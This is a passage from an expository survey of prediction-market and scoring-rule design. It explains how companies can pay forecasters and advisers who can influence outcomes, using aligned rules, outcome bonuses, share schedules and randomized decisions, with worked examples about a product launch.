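The minimum bill is nc, so the company can lower it by reducing n or c. Consulting five engineers instead of twenty cuts the worst case under the share offer from $2,000 to $500, but it may lose more than three quarters of the information. Conitzer gives an example in which two agents each observe a number that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the event happens if the numbers match. Similarly, suppose one engineer knows which of two file formats the new product writes, another knows which one the customers' software reads, and the launch works only if the formats match. Either engineer alone can say only that the chance of success is one half,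 but together they know whether the launch will work.

This example is also difficult for ordinary markets, because each engineer sees no reason to move a forecast of 1/2. Conitzer proposes asking each person for her fact, combining the facts, and paying each person according to how much her fact improves the combined forecast. These payments cancel as they do in a market, so the total stays small. But they also reward an engineer whose news overturns a confident forecast, so she still has a motive for sabotage.

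A less wasteful way to save money is to reserve aligned payments for people who can affect the outcome. Chakraborty and Das's *Trading On A Rigged Game* models markets in which some of the people who decide the outcome trade and others may not. Similarly, if only five of the twenty engineers work on the critical component, the company could offer shares to those five and run an ordinary market for the other fifteen. This would reduce its worst-case cost from $2,000 to $600.

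This depends on the company knowing who could sabotage the launch, and on nobody paying anyone else to do it. An outsider who moves the market from 1 to 0 gains $400 if the launch fails. She could offer an insider $250 to sabotage it, more than the $200 the insider would lose on her own share. If everyone received aligned payments, no forecaster could fund such a bribe by betting on failure.

Lowering c keeps everyone involved but gives each person less reason to make an effort. If the company has only $100 to spend on twenty shares, each can bring a profit of at most $5. Finding out whether the launch will succeed is then worth $2.50 to an engineer who starts at even odds, so she won't spend an afternoon on it. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) also uses a fixed budget, which total payments to the recommenders may never exceed. Its rules are strictly proper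 and never charge anyone, so honest reporting remains optimal at any scale for a recommender with no other interest in the result. But with $100 for twenty people, the incentive can't exceed 5 each if payments are never negative, and alignment lowers that ceiling to 2.5.

How small c can be depends on the cost of gathering the information, which the company usually doesn't know. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a principal who never learns what information each expert could have obtained or at what cost. They look for the payment scheme that minimizes the principal's worst-case regret, meaning the shortfall from the best result possible with full knowledge.

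Two other ways to cut the bill save little. The company could pay one engineer chosen at random, but to keep each engineer's incentive at $100 it would have to offer the winner twenty times as much, so the worst case is still $2,000. It could instead charge a $50 entry fee. Engineers who are free to decline would then treat the share as if it cost $150 and buy it only if they thought the chance of a launch was above three quarters. The fee lowers the most each engineer could gain to $50, but it also lowers the incentive to $50.

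A fee works better if the engineers have to accept it before they know anything about the launch, for example as part of their annual pay. If success and failure look equally likely at that point and each engineer expects to learn which it will be, she expects to earn $50 from the share offer, so a $50 fee leaves her no worse off on average. The company's worst-case cost falls to $1,000 and its average cost to zero. But an engineer who later learns that the launch will fail loses the $50 even if she reports it honestly.

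## Limited actions and partly known preferences: when fuller forecasts can be bought

The aligned rules described so far pay for a single number because they guard against an engineer who can bring about any shift, and serve a company that knows exactly what each outcome is worth. Few engineers have that much power, and few companies know their preferences that precisely. Shi and colleagues allow for both limits in the last part of their 2009 paper, and the company can then often pay for much more of the forecast.

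### Which shifts the rule has to guard against

Shi and colleagues describe the forecaster's power with an action model, which assigns to each distribution p the set A(p) of distributions she could turn it into. The set always contains p itself, because she can choose not to act. It also contains every mixture of its members, because she can toss a weighted coin to choose between actions.

The company's preferences become a set T of candidate utilities, any of which might be the right one. A shift from p to p' counts as harmful if the forecaster can bring it about and it lowers the company's expected utility under every candidate in T. The rule is aligned if

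G(p') ≤ G(p) for every harmful shift from p to p'

If T has one member and A(p) contains every distribution, this is the original definition. A shift no longer counts as harmful if the forecaster can't carry it out or if it isn't a loss under at least one candidate utility. Each shift excluded this way removes a constraint on G, so more rules qualify.

Suppose the company also wants a rain forecast for an outdoor party on launch day. Its engineers can't change the chance of rain, so the company can pay for that forecast with any proper rule. It still needs an aligned rule for the launch forecast, such as the Brier rule with a bonus of 1. If it adds the two payments, sabotage leaves the expected rain payment unchanged and can't raise the expected launch payment.

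The company then learns the chance of rain and the chance of a launch, but not how the two are connected. Asking for a separate launch forecast for each kind of weather can again reward the engineer for making a launch less likely. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.5, and the chance of a launch is 0.5 in either weather. If the company applies the aligned launch rule to the forecast for whichever weather occurs, an honest engineer has an expected payment of 1.25. She could instead fit a part that fails in the damp, so that the launch has a 0.98 chance on a dry day and no chance on a wet one. Her expected payment rises to 1.48, while the overall chance of a launch falls from 0.50 to 0.49. The separate forecasts are safe only if she can't make a launch more likely in one kind of weather by making it less likely in the other.

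### When only the ranking matters

The company's other question had three outcomes, from worst to best: a cancellation, a late launch and an on-time launch. Suppose an engineer can only push the project up or down this ranking. Holding back a part might turn an on-time launch into a late one, or a late launch into a cancellation. Helping might do the reverse, but nothing she does makes both extremes more likely at once. The company then doesn't need to put numbers on the outcomes, because pushing the project down the ranking is harmful under any numbers that fit it.

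Under this restriction, a proper rule is aligned if, for any report, a better outcome never pays less than a worse one. Suppose an engineer plans to shift probability toward worse outcomes, changing p to p', and then report p'. She would expect at least as much from reporting p' without interfering, because p puts more probability on better outcomes, which pay no less. Reporting p honestly would raise her expected payment further or leave it unchanged, because the rule is proper. So G(p') can't exceed G(p). The condition is also necessary, except for payments on outcomes to which the report assigns zero probability.

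The three-outcome Brier rule meets the condition if the company adds bonuses of 0 for a cancellation, 2 for a late launch and 4 for an on-time one. Without bonuses, the payments for two outcomes under the same report differ by twice the difference between their reported probabilities, so by at most 2. A gap of 2 between neighbouring bonuses is therefore enough to offset this difference.

| Reported chances (cancelled, late, on time) | Payment if cancelled | Payment if late | Payment if on time | Expected payment if honest |
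|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | −1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 4.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.02 | 2.62 | 4.22 | 2.58 |
| 0.3, 0, 0.7 | 0.02 | 1.42 | 4.82 | 3.38 |

The bonuses don't depend on the report, so the rule still elicits the whole distribution. An engineer who knows that the launch will be late expects 3.00 if she says so, and only 1.50 if she reports a coin flip between on time and cancelled. Under the rule that guards against every possible shift, she would have earned the same from either report. (The company can add 1 to every payment if it doesn't want anyone to end up owing it money.)

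Shi and colleagues prove a more general result about bonuses. Each harmful shift can be pictured as an arrow from p to p'. If every arrow lies within some fixed angle, smaller than 90 degrees, of a single direction, the company can align any proper rule with bounded payments by adding a constant bonus for each outcome. Their bonuses have an overall size of M/ε, where M is a limit on how steep G can be and ε is the cosine of the widest angle between an arrow and that direction.

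This explains why bonuses worked for the launch-or-no-launch question but failed for three outcomes. With two outcomes, every harmful arrow points towards failure. With three outcomes, exact utilities and an all-powerful engineer, the arrows fill a half-plane. Some come arbitrarily close to 90 degrees, so ε would have to be zero. The ranking restriction removes the arrows near the edge of the half-plane.

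### A worker who can be slow but not fast

In *Predicting Your Own Effort*, Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012) work out a restricted case for software teams. A worker tells his manager what he knows about a task he is about to do, and the manager predicts how long it will take. The worker can't finish sooner than his best effort allows, but he can slow down, or finish and pretend he hasn't.

A rule that rewards only accuracy gives the worker a reason to hide finished work until the predicted day. Suppose the deadline is day 10 and the manager and worker each receive $100 minus the square of the prediction error in days. If the manager predicted six days and the worker finishes in four, they get $96 each. If the worker hides the finished work until day six, they get $100 each. Paying the worker separately for speed doesn't necessarily help. One scheme in the paper pays him twice the predicted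 time minus the actual time, while the manager's pay depends on accuracy. The worker then benefits from a long prediction, so the two can agree on one and the worker can slow down to make it come true.

Bacon and colleagues show that the worker always gives his best effort exactly when, for any fixed prediction, a later finish never pays him more. They then find all the differentiable rules that also make him share his information, make the manager report the expected completion time, and leave the pair nothing to gain by colluding. In the example, the company can achieve all of this by adding the square of the number of days left before the deadline to each person's pay. If the prediction is six days, each of them is paid $132 if the job finishes on day four and $116 if the worker waits until day six. This addition is again a bonus that depends on the outcome and not on the report.

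Their rules elicit only the average completion time. They note that a generalized version of Shi and colleagues' theorem would give the same result for a suitable choice of the company's utility, but they find it simpler to derive the rules directly. A company that wanted the whole distribution could treat each day as a separate outcome and add to the Brier score a bonus that rises by 2 for each day earlier the work is completed. With ten possible days, the bonus for the earliest would be 18, while the Brier score ranges only from −1 to 1.

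### The gamble that breaks the ranking rule

The bonuses of 0, 2 and 4 protect the company only while engineers can't make cancellation and an on-time launch both more likely at once. Suppose the company values a late launch at 0.8, with a cancellation still worth 0 and an on-time launch worth 1. The current supplier is reliable but slow, so the launch is certain to be late. If an engineer switches to a faster supplier that might fail altogether, the project has a 30 per cent chance of being cancelled and a 70 per cent chance of launching on time.

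The company's expected utility falls from 0.8 to 0.7, while the engineer's expected payment rises from 3.00 to 3.38, as the first and last rows of the table show. She doesn't have to lie, and under every report a better outcome still pays her at least as much as a worse one. The rule fails because the shift moves probability toward both better and worse outcomes, and whether that helps the company depends on how much it values a late launch.

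Bonuses of 0, 3.2 and 4, matched to the company's utilities, would make this switch unprofitable. But an engineer who can bring about any shift could still profit from other harmful ones, as with the three-outcome bonuses tried earlier.

The gamble is tempting only because the engineer can't get its benefit without its risk. If she could gain the 0.7 chance of an on-time launch without adding any risk of cancellation, her expected payment would be 3.98, and she would lose money by letting the remaining 0.3 turn into a cancellation. The ranking rule is therefore still safe when the engineer can change different parts of the project independently, but it is unsafe when an action that improves one part necessarily endangers another.

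### Two ways to treat uncertain preferences

Now suppose the engineer can again do anything, but the company is unsure what a late launch is worth. Its finance department puts the value at 0.5 and its marketing department at 0.8. Both agree that a cancellation is worth 0 and an on-time launch 1.

Under Shi and colleagues' definition, a shift counts as harmful only if both departments would object to it. This leaves room for useful rules, and it is possible to work out the smallest bonuses that make the Brier rule aligned. Let a be the lowest candidate value of a late launch and b the highest, and let L and E be the bonuses for a late and an on-time launch, with no bonus for a cancellation. Two extreme shifts decide the matter:

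- Replacing a late launch with a gamble that has a chance a of being on time. Both departments object if the chance is slightly lower. The Brier score by itself can reward this shift by up to twice the larger of a and 1 − a, so L must be at least aE plus that amount.
- Replacing a gamble that has a chance b of being on time with a late launch. The Brier score can reward this by up to 2, so bE must be at least L + 2.

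Every other harmful shift is a combination of these two. Together the conditions require

E ≥ (2 + 2 max(a, 1 − a)) / (b − a)

| What the company knows about the value of a late launch | Smallest bonus if late | Smallest bonus if on time |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhere between 0 and 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.5 or 0.51 | 151 | 300 |
| Exactly 0.5 | none is enough | none is enough |

The top row gives the same bonuses as the ranking rule, because a company that knows only the ranking can be sure of a loss only when the project drops in that ranking.

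A company pays less for a full forecast when it knows less about its own preferences, because the rule protects it less. With bonuses of 0, 6 and 10, an engineer expects 7.00 if the launch is certain to be late and 7.58 if she switches to the risky supplier. By finance's figures, the switch raises the company's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.7, so finance would welcome it. If marketing's figure is correct, the company has paid her to do harm, even though the rule meets the definition of aligned.

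The company could adopt a stricter standard and count a shift as harmful if either department would object. Shi and colleagues dismiss this alternative in a footnote because, when two utilities represent different preferences, the only aligned rule is one with a constant expected payment.

The reason is that equal expected utility means equal expected payment, as shown earlier, and this must now hold for both departments' figures. Marketing assigns a value of 0.5 both to a coin flip between on time and cancelled and to a 0.625 chance of a late launch with cancellation otherwise, so these two gambles must have the same expected payment. Finance values the second gamble at 0.3125, the same as a 0.3125 chance of an on-time launch with cancellation otherwise, so that gamble must have the same expected payment too. Repeating the two steps lowers the chance of an on-time launch to about 0.195,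 then 0.122, and as close to zero as one likes, without changing the expected payment. Similar steps lead down from a chance of 0.99. An engineer would therefore expect the same payment whether success or cancellation was nearly certain, and the company could again offer only a flat fee.

The company could say how likely each department is to be right. If it thinks the two figures are equally likely, a late launch has an expected value of 0.65. The company then has one utility for each outcome and can guard against every shift that lowers expected utility. But this returns it to the exact case, where it can pay only for a forecast of expected utility. To buy a full forecast from an all-powerful engineer, it has to leave some disagreement unresolved and accept whatever harm the engineer does within that disagreement.

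### The bill for many forecasters

The total payment still grows with the number of forecasters when their actions are limited. Shi and colleagues prove an overpayment result for the extended model too, but they first have to strengthen the measure of incentive. The company could satisfy the old measure, incentive c, with an ordinary market on the rain alone. This market would be safe, because nobody can tamper with the rain, and it would stay cheap with any number of traders, but the company would learn nothing about the launch.

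They therefore require uniform incentives, meaning that an honest report must earn at least f(x) more in expectation than any other report, where x is the distance between the two and f is a convex function that is positive for every error. The Brier rule satisfies this with f(x) = x². If an honest forecaster never expects to lose money, an aligned mechanism with n forecasters costs at least n·f(d/2) in the worst case, where d is the length of the largest harmful shift.

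To derive this minimum, let the largest harmful shift run from p to p', and let q be their midpoint. An engineer who reports q when the truth is p or p' earns at least f(d/2) less than by reporting the truth. The average of what reporting q earns at p and p' equals what it earns at q, which is G(q) and can't be negative. So the average of G(p) and G(p') is at least f(d/2). Because the shift is harmful, G(p) is no lower than G(p'), so G(p) is also at least f(d/2). This holds for every engineer whatever the others report, so if all n correctly report p, the company owes at least n times that amount.

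Suppose the company multiplies the three-outcome Brier payments by $400 and asks twenty engineers. If any of them could turn a certain on-time launch into a certain cancellation, the minimum is $200 each, or $4,000 in total. If the worst any of them can do is move ten percentage points of probability from a late launch to a cancellation, the minimum falls to $2 each, or $40 in total. The total still grows in proportion to the number of engineers, but each one adds $2 instead of $200.

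That figure is only a lower bound, and the ranking rule costs far more. The company can safely deduct $400 from each engineer's payment, which reduces the expected payment to zero when cancellation is certain. But when an on-time launch is certain, it would still pay $1,600 to each engineer who correctly forecasts it. Reducing the engineers' influence on the outcome doesn't shrink these bonuses, because an aligned rule can't reward even the smallest harmful use of that influence.

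Shi and colleagues conclude that letting people join an aligned market freely may be impractical, since some would come for the subsidy and contribute no new information. They think a market inside an organization may be workable because the number of participants is naturally limited.

### How a company could know what its forecasters can do

A designer who chooses a rule for limited actions assumes that the limits are real, and can't check this from the payments. As Cai and colleagues observe, the designer in the principal-aligned setting sees only which state of the world occurs and pays accordingly. A cancellation caused by a bad supplier looks the same as one caused by bad luck, so the designer needs other evidence that the forecaster's actions are limited.

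Physical limits on what forecasters can do are the most dependable, but the Paris temperature bets suggest that they may not protect the record of the event. A company that pays for rain forecasts with an ordinary proper rule should take its readings from an instrument its forecasters can't reach.

Other limits on what a worker can do hold only if someone checks the work. Bacon and colleagues assume that a worker can claim a task is complete only when it is. A software company could try to enforce this with automated tests or a review by someone else. If the checks are weak, the worker can hand in unfinished code on day two and collect the large bonus for speed that was meant to stop him from hiding finished work.

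The ranking restriction is the hardest to rely on, because gambles are a normal part of running a project. Choosing a fast but unreliable supplier, skipping a round of tests or adopting a new tool can make both the best and the worst outcomes more likely. A ban on sabotage wouldn't cover these choices, since an engineer might make any of them in good faith. The company could prevent forecasters from making such choices on their own, for instance by requiring a manager who receives no forecasting payments to approve any change of supplier.

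If the company guards against actions an engineer can't take, it pays more than it needs to or learns less than it could, but if it overlooks an action she can take, it may be paying her to do damage. At the $400 scale, switching to the risky supplier raises the expected payment by $152 for each engineer whose forecast takes the switch into account. If all twenty know about the switch, the company has offered them an extra $3,040 in expected payments for a decision it would have refused to approve.

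## An expert who recommends the action: paying in shares of the result

A company that forbids its engineers to switch suppliers may still ask one of them which supplier to use. If the company follows her advice, she influences the launch even if she does no work on the project. Papers on this situation call her an expert. She recommends an action and predicts its result, and the company takes the action and pays her after seeing the outcome. It never learns what the other actions would have produced.

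Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied the resulting incentives in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). Their principal asks for each action's chance of success and takes the action with the highest reported chance. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* adapts their example, in which one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. Suppose the first action is using supplier A and the second is using supplier B. Under the Brier rule, if the expert reports honestly, the company chooses A and she expects a payment of 0.75. If she instead reports 0.2 for A and the true 0.25 for B, the company chooses B and she expects 0.8125. Nobody can check her false forecast for A because the company never uses A.

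Othman and Sandholm show that every symmetric scoring rule fails this way. A rule is symmetric if it treats success and failure alike, so that a forecast of 0.8 pays as much after a success as a forecast of 0.2 pays after a failure. An honest expert then expects the same payment from an action with a 0.2 chance of success as from one with a 0.8 chance. Good advice requires that her expected payment never fall as the chance of success rises, so it must be the same for every chance from 0.2 to 0.8. The same argument applies to every pair of chances that add up to 1, so only a flat fee remains.

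With more outcomes, bad advice can pay many times as much as good advice. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, the best action leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability, while another action always leads to one bad outcome. The Brier rule pays 1 for recommending the bad action and an average of 1/m for recommending the best one, so with ten outcomes the bad recommendation earns ten times as much.

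Markets have the same weakness. Robin Hanson proposed running one market for each possible action, choosing the action with the best forecast, and cancelling all trades in the other markets. A trader who wants the company to choose B can push down the forecast for A at no cost, because the company cancels her bets on A once it chooses B.

### What the company can pay for

Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which payment rules work when the principal always takes the action that looks best. They call a decision scoring rule proper if an expert, whatever she believes about the actions, can do no better than to recommend the one she thinks is best and honestly predict its result.

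Such a rule can strictly reward honesty only about the recommendation itself and the recommended action's expected utility, the same limit already described for an all-powerful engineer.

The company may know something the expert does not, such as whether a rival plans to launch first. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the expert recommends an action for each case, and the company follows the recommendation that applies. The company can also use any strictly proper scoring rule to pay her for forecasting which case holds, because her advice can't change the rival's plans.

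These limits determine the form of the payment. Suppose a late launch is worth exactly as much to the company as a coin flip between an on-time launch and a cancellation. The average payment must then be the same for the late launch and the coin flip, so the payment for a late launch must be halfway between the payments for an on-time launch and a cancellation.

In general, the payment for any given report is a straight-line function of the utility of the actual outcome. The line can slope upward or be level, but it can't slope downward, because the expert could then earn more by making the same report and recommending the worst action.

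### A rising price for shares

A shareholder receives a straight-line payment. The slope is the number of shares she holds, and the rest is a fixed amount that includes the price she paid for them. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every proper decision scoring rule is equivalent to offering the expert shares in the principal's project, with each further share costing at least as much as the one before.

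Suppose the company's project will be worth between $0 and $10 million, and each share pays $1,000 for every $1 million of that value. The first share costs $500, the second $1,500, the third $2,500, and so on up to the tenth at $9,500. An expert whose recommended plan has an expected value of $6 million expects $6,000 from each share. She buys the sixth share at $5,500 and declines the seventh at $6,500.

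| Expected value of the recommended plan | Shares bought | Total price | Expected payout | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 2 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| $4 million | 4 | $8,000 | $16,000 | $8,000 |
| $6 million | 6 | $18,000 | $36,000 | $18,000 |
| $8 million | 8 | $32,000 | $64,000 | $32,000 |

If she knows of one plan worth $6 million and another worth $4 million, recommending the worse one costs her $10,000 in expected profit. If she recommends the $6 million plan but exaggerates its value by buying eight shares, she pays $32,000 for an expected payout of $48,000, so her expected profit falls from $18,000 to $16,000.

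From a purchase of six shares, the company learns that she expects the project to be worth between $5.5 million and $6.5 million. Smaller shares would narrow the range. With a continuous schedule, an expert who reports an expected value of m million dollars receives

$1,000 × (m·y − m²/2)

where y is the actual value in millions. This has the same form as the simplest rule that Oesterheld and Conitzer give for eliciting expected utility.

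The price schedule has to be the same for every recommendation. If the company offered cheaper shares when it followed a riskier plan, the expert might recommend that plan for the discount.

She also needs to own at least part of a share to have a reason to recommend the best plan. Under the schedule in the table, an expert whose best plan is worth less than $500,000 buys no shares, so she loses nothing by recommending a worse plan. The company can prevent this by giving her one share at the start. If it gave her that share and sold no others, she would still recommend the best plan, but the company wouldn't learn how much she expected it to be worth.

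The expert bears risk under this scheme. With six shares, she gains $42,000 if the project turns out to be worth $10 million and loses $18,000 if it is worth nothing. The calculations assume, as before, that she cares only about her average payment.

### The same rule as for an all-powerful forecaster

The aligned payment for a forecaster who can bring about any shift is g(m) + g'(m)(u_i − m), where m is the reported expected utility and u_i is the utility of the actual outcome. If g(m) is m²/2, this becomes m·u_i − m²/2, the share schedule just described. The slope g'(m) is the number of shares. Because g is convex, a higher report never gives the forecaster fewer shares, and because g never decreases, the number of shares is never negative.

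Othman and Sandholm's own solution for two outcomes pays 2r − r² after a success and −r² after a failure, where r is the chance of success the expert reports for the chosen action. This is also a rule from an earlier section, the Brier rule with a bonus of 1 for a launch, minus a fixed charge of 1. The expert now expects 0.25 from recommending supplier A and 0.0625 from recommending supplier B. Chen and Kash's *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (2011) extends the rule to any number of outcomes by replacing the chance of success with expected utility.

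The two problems have the same solution because an expert who chooses a recommendation also chooses a distribution of outcomes. An all-powerful engineer could choose any distribution, while the expert has only a short list of actions. But the company is asking her because it doesn't know which distributions those actions would produce. Its payment rule has to work for every pair of distributions her actions might produce, so the rule must meet the same requirements as if she could choose any distribution.

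### Several experts

When several experts know different things, the company can ask each one to report what she knows and to recommend an action for every combination of facts the others might report. It then selects one recommendation, for instance by majority vote, and pays each expert under her own share schedule. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning no expert gains by lying if the others are honest.

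They also prove a result in the other direction. Suppose the other experts' reports don't rule out any conclusion about the actions that one expert's information might support. Then every mechanism that reliably leads to the best action must pay her by a proper decision scoring rule.

So no expert may profit from the project's failure. In a stock market, a trader who thinks a company is overvalued can short-sell it by selling borrowed shares and buying them back after the price falls. An expert with a short position would have a reason to recommend a plan that fails. Under the share schedule, she can express pessimism only by buying fewer shares.

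The company also can't pay experts according to how much they change its mind, as an ordinary prediction market does. Suppose an engineer is about to inspect the two suppliers. She has a 75% chance of finding that the project would be worth $6 million with A and $2 million with B, and a 25% chance of finding the reverse. Without an inspection, the company would choose A, for an expected value of $5 million.

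Her report changes nothing if she finds that A is better, and saves the company $4 million if she finds that B is better. Under the share schedule she expects a profit of $18,000 in both cases, because the recommended supplier is worth $6 million each time. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that two findings must pay the same if they lead to the same expected utility and give the expert the same information about what the others know, so this is unavoidable.

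She still gains from the inspection. If she skipped it, she would recommend A, buy five shares and expect a profit of $12,500, which is $5,500 less than she expects with it. The rule rewards her for finding out which supplier is better, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer surprises the company.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the company could direct more money to useful experts by basing each expert's shares on the value of her information before anyone knows what it is. In the example, the inspection raises the project's expected value from $5 million to $6 million, so the company could offer shares in proportion to that $1 million gain. It could pay nothing to someone whose knowledge can't affect the decision. This would also reduce the cost of consulting many people, but the company would need a good idea in advance of what each of them might find out.

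The principal doesn't need to pay in shares when an expert can't overrule the recommendation. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two experts. The first knows the best action half of the time, and when he names it, the principal always follows his advice and pays him in proportion to the result. The second expert then can't influence the choice, so the principal can pay her a Brier score for a full forecast. When the first expert knows nothing, the second makes the recommendation and the principal pays her by a proper decision scoring rule.

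### Choosing at random

The company can get honest forecasts for every action if it chooses partly at random. Othman and Sandholm proved that it can't if the forecasts fully determine the action, since the expert can then misreport the forecasts for actions the company won't take. Chen and Kash characterized the proper rules for every method of choosing, including random ones. The main change from an ordinary scoring rule is that the company divides part of the payment by the probability with which it chose the action it took.

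In a simple version, the company has a 0.99 probability of using the supplier that looks better and a 0.01 probability of using the other. It then pays the expert the Brier score for the forecast about the supplier it used, divided by the probability of using that supplier. The score for the other supplier is therefore multiplied by 100 but paid in only one case in a hundred. On average, the expert receives the sum of the two Brier scores, as if the company had tried both suppliers.

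Suppose the scores are in units of $1,000. An expert who honestly reports 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B expects to earn $750 plus $812.50. If she reports 0.2 for A, the company will probably choose B, but her expected payment falls by $90 because her forecast for A is wrong. The choice of supplier no longer affects her expected payment.

This method requires the company to use the worse supplier some of the time, and to pay very large sums when it does. An expert who forecasts honestly usually receives about $758. If the draw selects B, she receives $43,750 after a success and $93,750 after a failure. If the company lowers the chance of using the worse supplier to one in 10,000, the largest payment rises to more than $9 million.

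The expert must also believe that the company will follow the draw. A board that has just learned that A is twice as likely to succeed has a strong reason to ignore a draw that selects B. If the expert expects this, she can again misreport A without being found out. Oesterheld and Conitzer study principals who always choose the best-looking action partly because many firms cannot or will not commit to choosing at random.

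Chen and Kash give another random rule that avoids the enormous payments. The principal chooses each action with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success. The expert receives twice the sum of the reported chances, minus the sum of their squares, if the action succeeds, and owes the sum of the squares if it fails. In the supplier example, she receives $1,187.50 after a success and owes $312.50 after a failure. But the company uses supplier B a third of the time, which lowers the chance of a successful launch from 0.50 to about 0.42.

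Random choice also allows markets with many traders. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) proposes a version in which people buy and sell contracts instead of submitting probabilities. It offers the same expected payoff as the version based on scoring rules, though the payoffs may be distributed differently. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that moves the organizer's risk to a third party, who would have to be willing to cover a rare but very large payment.

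None of this protects the company from an expert who can interfere with the project as well as advise on it. Under the version with two Brier scores, she could raise her expected score for supplier A from $750 to $1,000 by ensuring that A fails and predicting the failure.

### A small payment for accuracy

If the company doesn't want to choose at random, it can still obtain a full forecast for the action it takes, provided it knows that the actions differ enough in value. It can use the earlier method from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, which adds a small accuracy score to a payment based on realized utility.

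Suppose the company values a cancellation at 0, a late launch at 0.5 and an on-time launch at 1. Plan A has a 0.6 chance of an on-time launch and otherwise ends in a cancellation, so its expected utility is 0.6. Plan B is certain to end in a late launch, so its expected utility is 0.5. The company doesn't know the plans' expected utilities, but it knows they differ by more than 0.05. It pays the expert $100,000 times the utility of the outcome, plus an accuracy bonus of $5,000 times a Brier score rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

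An honest expert who recommends plan A expects $60,000 for the outcome and $3,800 for accuracy. If she recommends plan B, she earns the full $5,000 for accuracy but only $50,000 for the outcome. Recommending plan B would therefore cost her $8,800, even though it is easier to predict.

However, the expert has little incentive to report precise probabilities. If she recommends plan A but reports the chance of an on-time launch as 0.5 instead of 0.6, her expected payment falls by only $50. If correcting that error took a day's work, she probably wouldn't bother. The company could pay more for accuracy, but only if it were sure of a larger gap between the plans or willing to raise the payment for the outcome as well.

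If the company is wrong about the gap, the expert may recommend the worse plan. Suppose a late launch is actually worth 0.59. Plan B then pays her $64,000 and plan A $63,800, so she recommends B even though A is better by 0.01. The plan she recommends can never be worse than the best one by more than 0.05 in expected utility, because she can gain at most $5,000 from accuracy. The paper suggests that a principal might reasonably assume a large gap when deciding whether to take a single high-risk, high-reward action, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign.

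The method has two further requirements. The first is that the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. The paper illustrates this with Covid-19. A forecast of many cases may lead a government to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low. A forecast of few cases leads it to do nothing, and cases rise. No single forecast can be right, but a pair of forecasts, one with distancing and one without, can be. The pair would also fail if people changed their behaviour in response to the published numbers, whatever the government did. The same would happen at the company if a gloomy forecast for the chosen plan discouraged the staff carrying it out.

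Second, the principal must take the action that looks best according to the report. The paper proves that ordinary scoring rules fail in general when forecasts can influence the choice of action in any way. Compared with an accurate forecast, a false one could lead to an action whose result is easier to predict, so the expert would earn more by lying.

### When the company sees more than one result

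A company that uses the same plan several times can also estimate a forecast's error from the repeated results and subtract the part that comes from chance, using a method from the same paper. Suppose the company launches the product in two cities under one plan, and each launch independently succeeds with probability p. The expert reports f as the probability of success.

| Successful launches | Penalty |
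|---|---|
| None | f² |
| One | −f(1 − f), which is a bonus |
| Both | (1 − f)² |

Her expected penalty is (f − p)², which is zero for every honest forecast, whether the launches are almost certain to succeed or have an even chance. She therefore gains nothing by recommending a plan just because its results are easy to predict. With a single launch, only a flat fee could remove that incentive.

These payments don't give her a positive reason to recommend the better plan, and she can still misreport the plan the company rejects without losing money. They also work only if the two launches are independent. If she could arrange for exactly one city to succeed, she would collect the bonus every time, and the bonus would be largest if she forecast 0.5.

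## Forecasters with costs and stakes of their own

An engineer who deletes a critical component may lose her job if the company finds out, and she gives up any career benefit from a successful launch. The rules described so far leave out these losses because they are designed for a forecaster who cares only about her payment. If the company knows how much she would lose by sabotaging the launch, it can use a cheaper rule. But some harmful choices save the forecaster effort or earn her money elsewhere, and then even an aligned rule may not be enough to deter her.

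### When a cost is enough to deter harm

Suppose that shifting the probabilities from p to p' costs the engineer K dollars more than leaving the project alone. She gains nothing from the shift if

G(p') − G(p) ≤ K

An aligned rule keeps the left side at or below zero for every harmful shift. The weaker condition allows positive values up to the cost.

Under the Brier rule, she can gain at most 1/4 from sabotage, or k/4 if the company multiplies the payments by k. If sabotage costs her $100, the plain Brier rule is therefore safe for any k up to $400.

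The rule's incentive for accuracy, the c of the overpayment result, is also k/4. The two amounts are equal for any two-outcome rule that treats launch and failure alike, because the safest dummy report is then 1/2, which is also where certainty is worth most to the forecaster. A company that relies on cost alone can't offer an incentive for accuracy larger than the cost of sabotage. Low stakes keep the forecaster from sabotage, but they also give her less reason to do research.

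The job determines how low the stakes must be. If a saboteur has a one-in-fifty chance of losing a position she values at $50,000, sabotage costs her $1,000 on average, and k could be $4,000. If she could do the same damage through an ordinary-looking mistake that nobody would investigate, k should be close to zero.

Stakes must be even lower in a market, because a saboteur can earn the full k when everyone expects the launch to succeed. If sabotage costs $100, the market is safe only up to k = $100, where the incentive for accuracy is $25.

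The condition also assumes that the engineer learns nothing between reporting and acting. Suppose she reports 0.1 under the $400 rule, and a colleague then repairs the main fault and raises the chance of a launch to 0.9. She can raise her expected payment by $256 by undoing the repair. An aligned rule would give her no reason to do this, because it never pays her more for a failure than for a launch.

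The company can combine a cost with a partial bonus. With k at $400, the incentive for accuracy is $100 in every row of this table.

| Bonus for a launch | Largest gain from sabotage |
|---|---|
| $0 | $100.00 |
| $100 | $56.25 |
| $200 | $25.00 |
| $300 | $6.25 |
| $400 | $0.00 |

Paying half of the full bonus removes three quarters of the temptation to sabotage. If sabotage costs each engineer at least $25, the company can halve the bonuses without weakening the incentive for accuracy.

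A stake that the engineer already has in the launch works like a bonus. If a successful launch would bring her a promotion worth $200, she can gain at most $25 from sabotage under the plain $400 rule. A fixed $200 cost of sabotage would deter her completely. The promotion deters her less because she loses little by sabotaging a launch that would probably have failed anyway.

### Two workers and a market on their project

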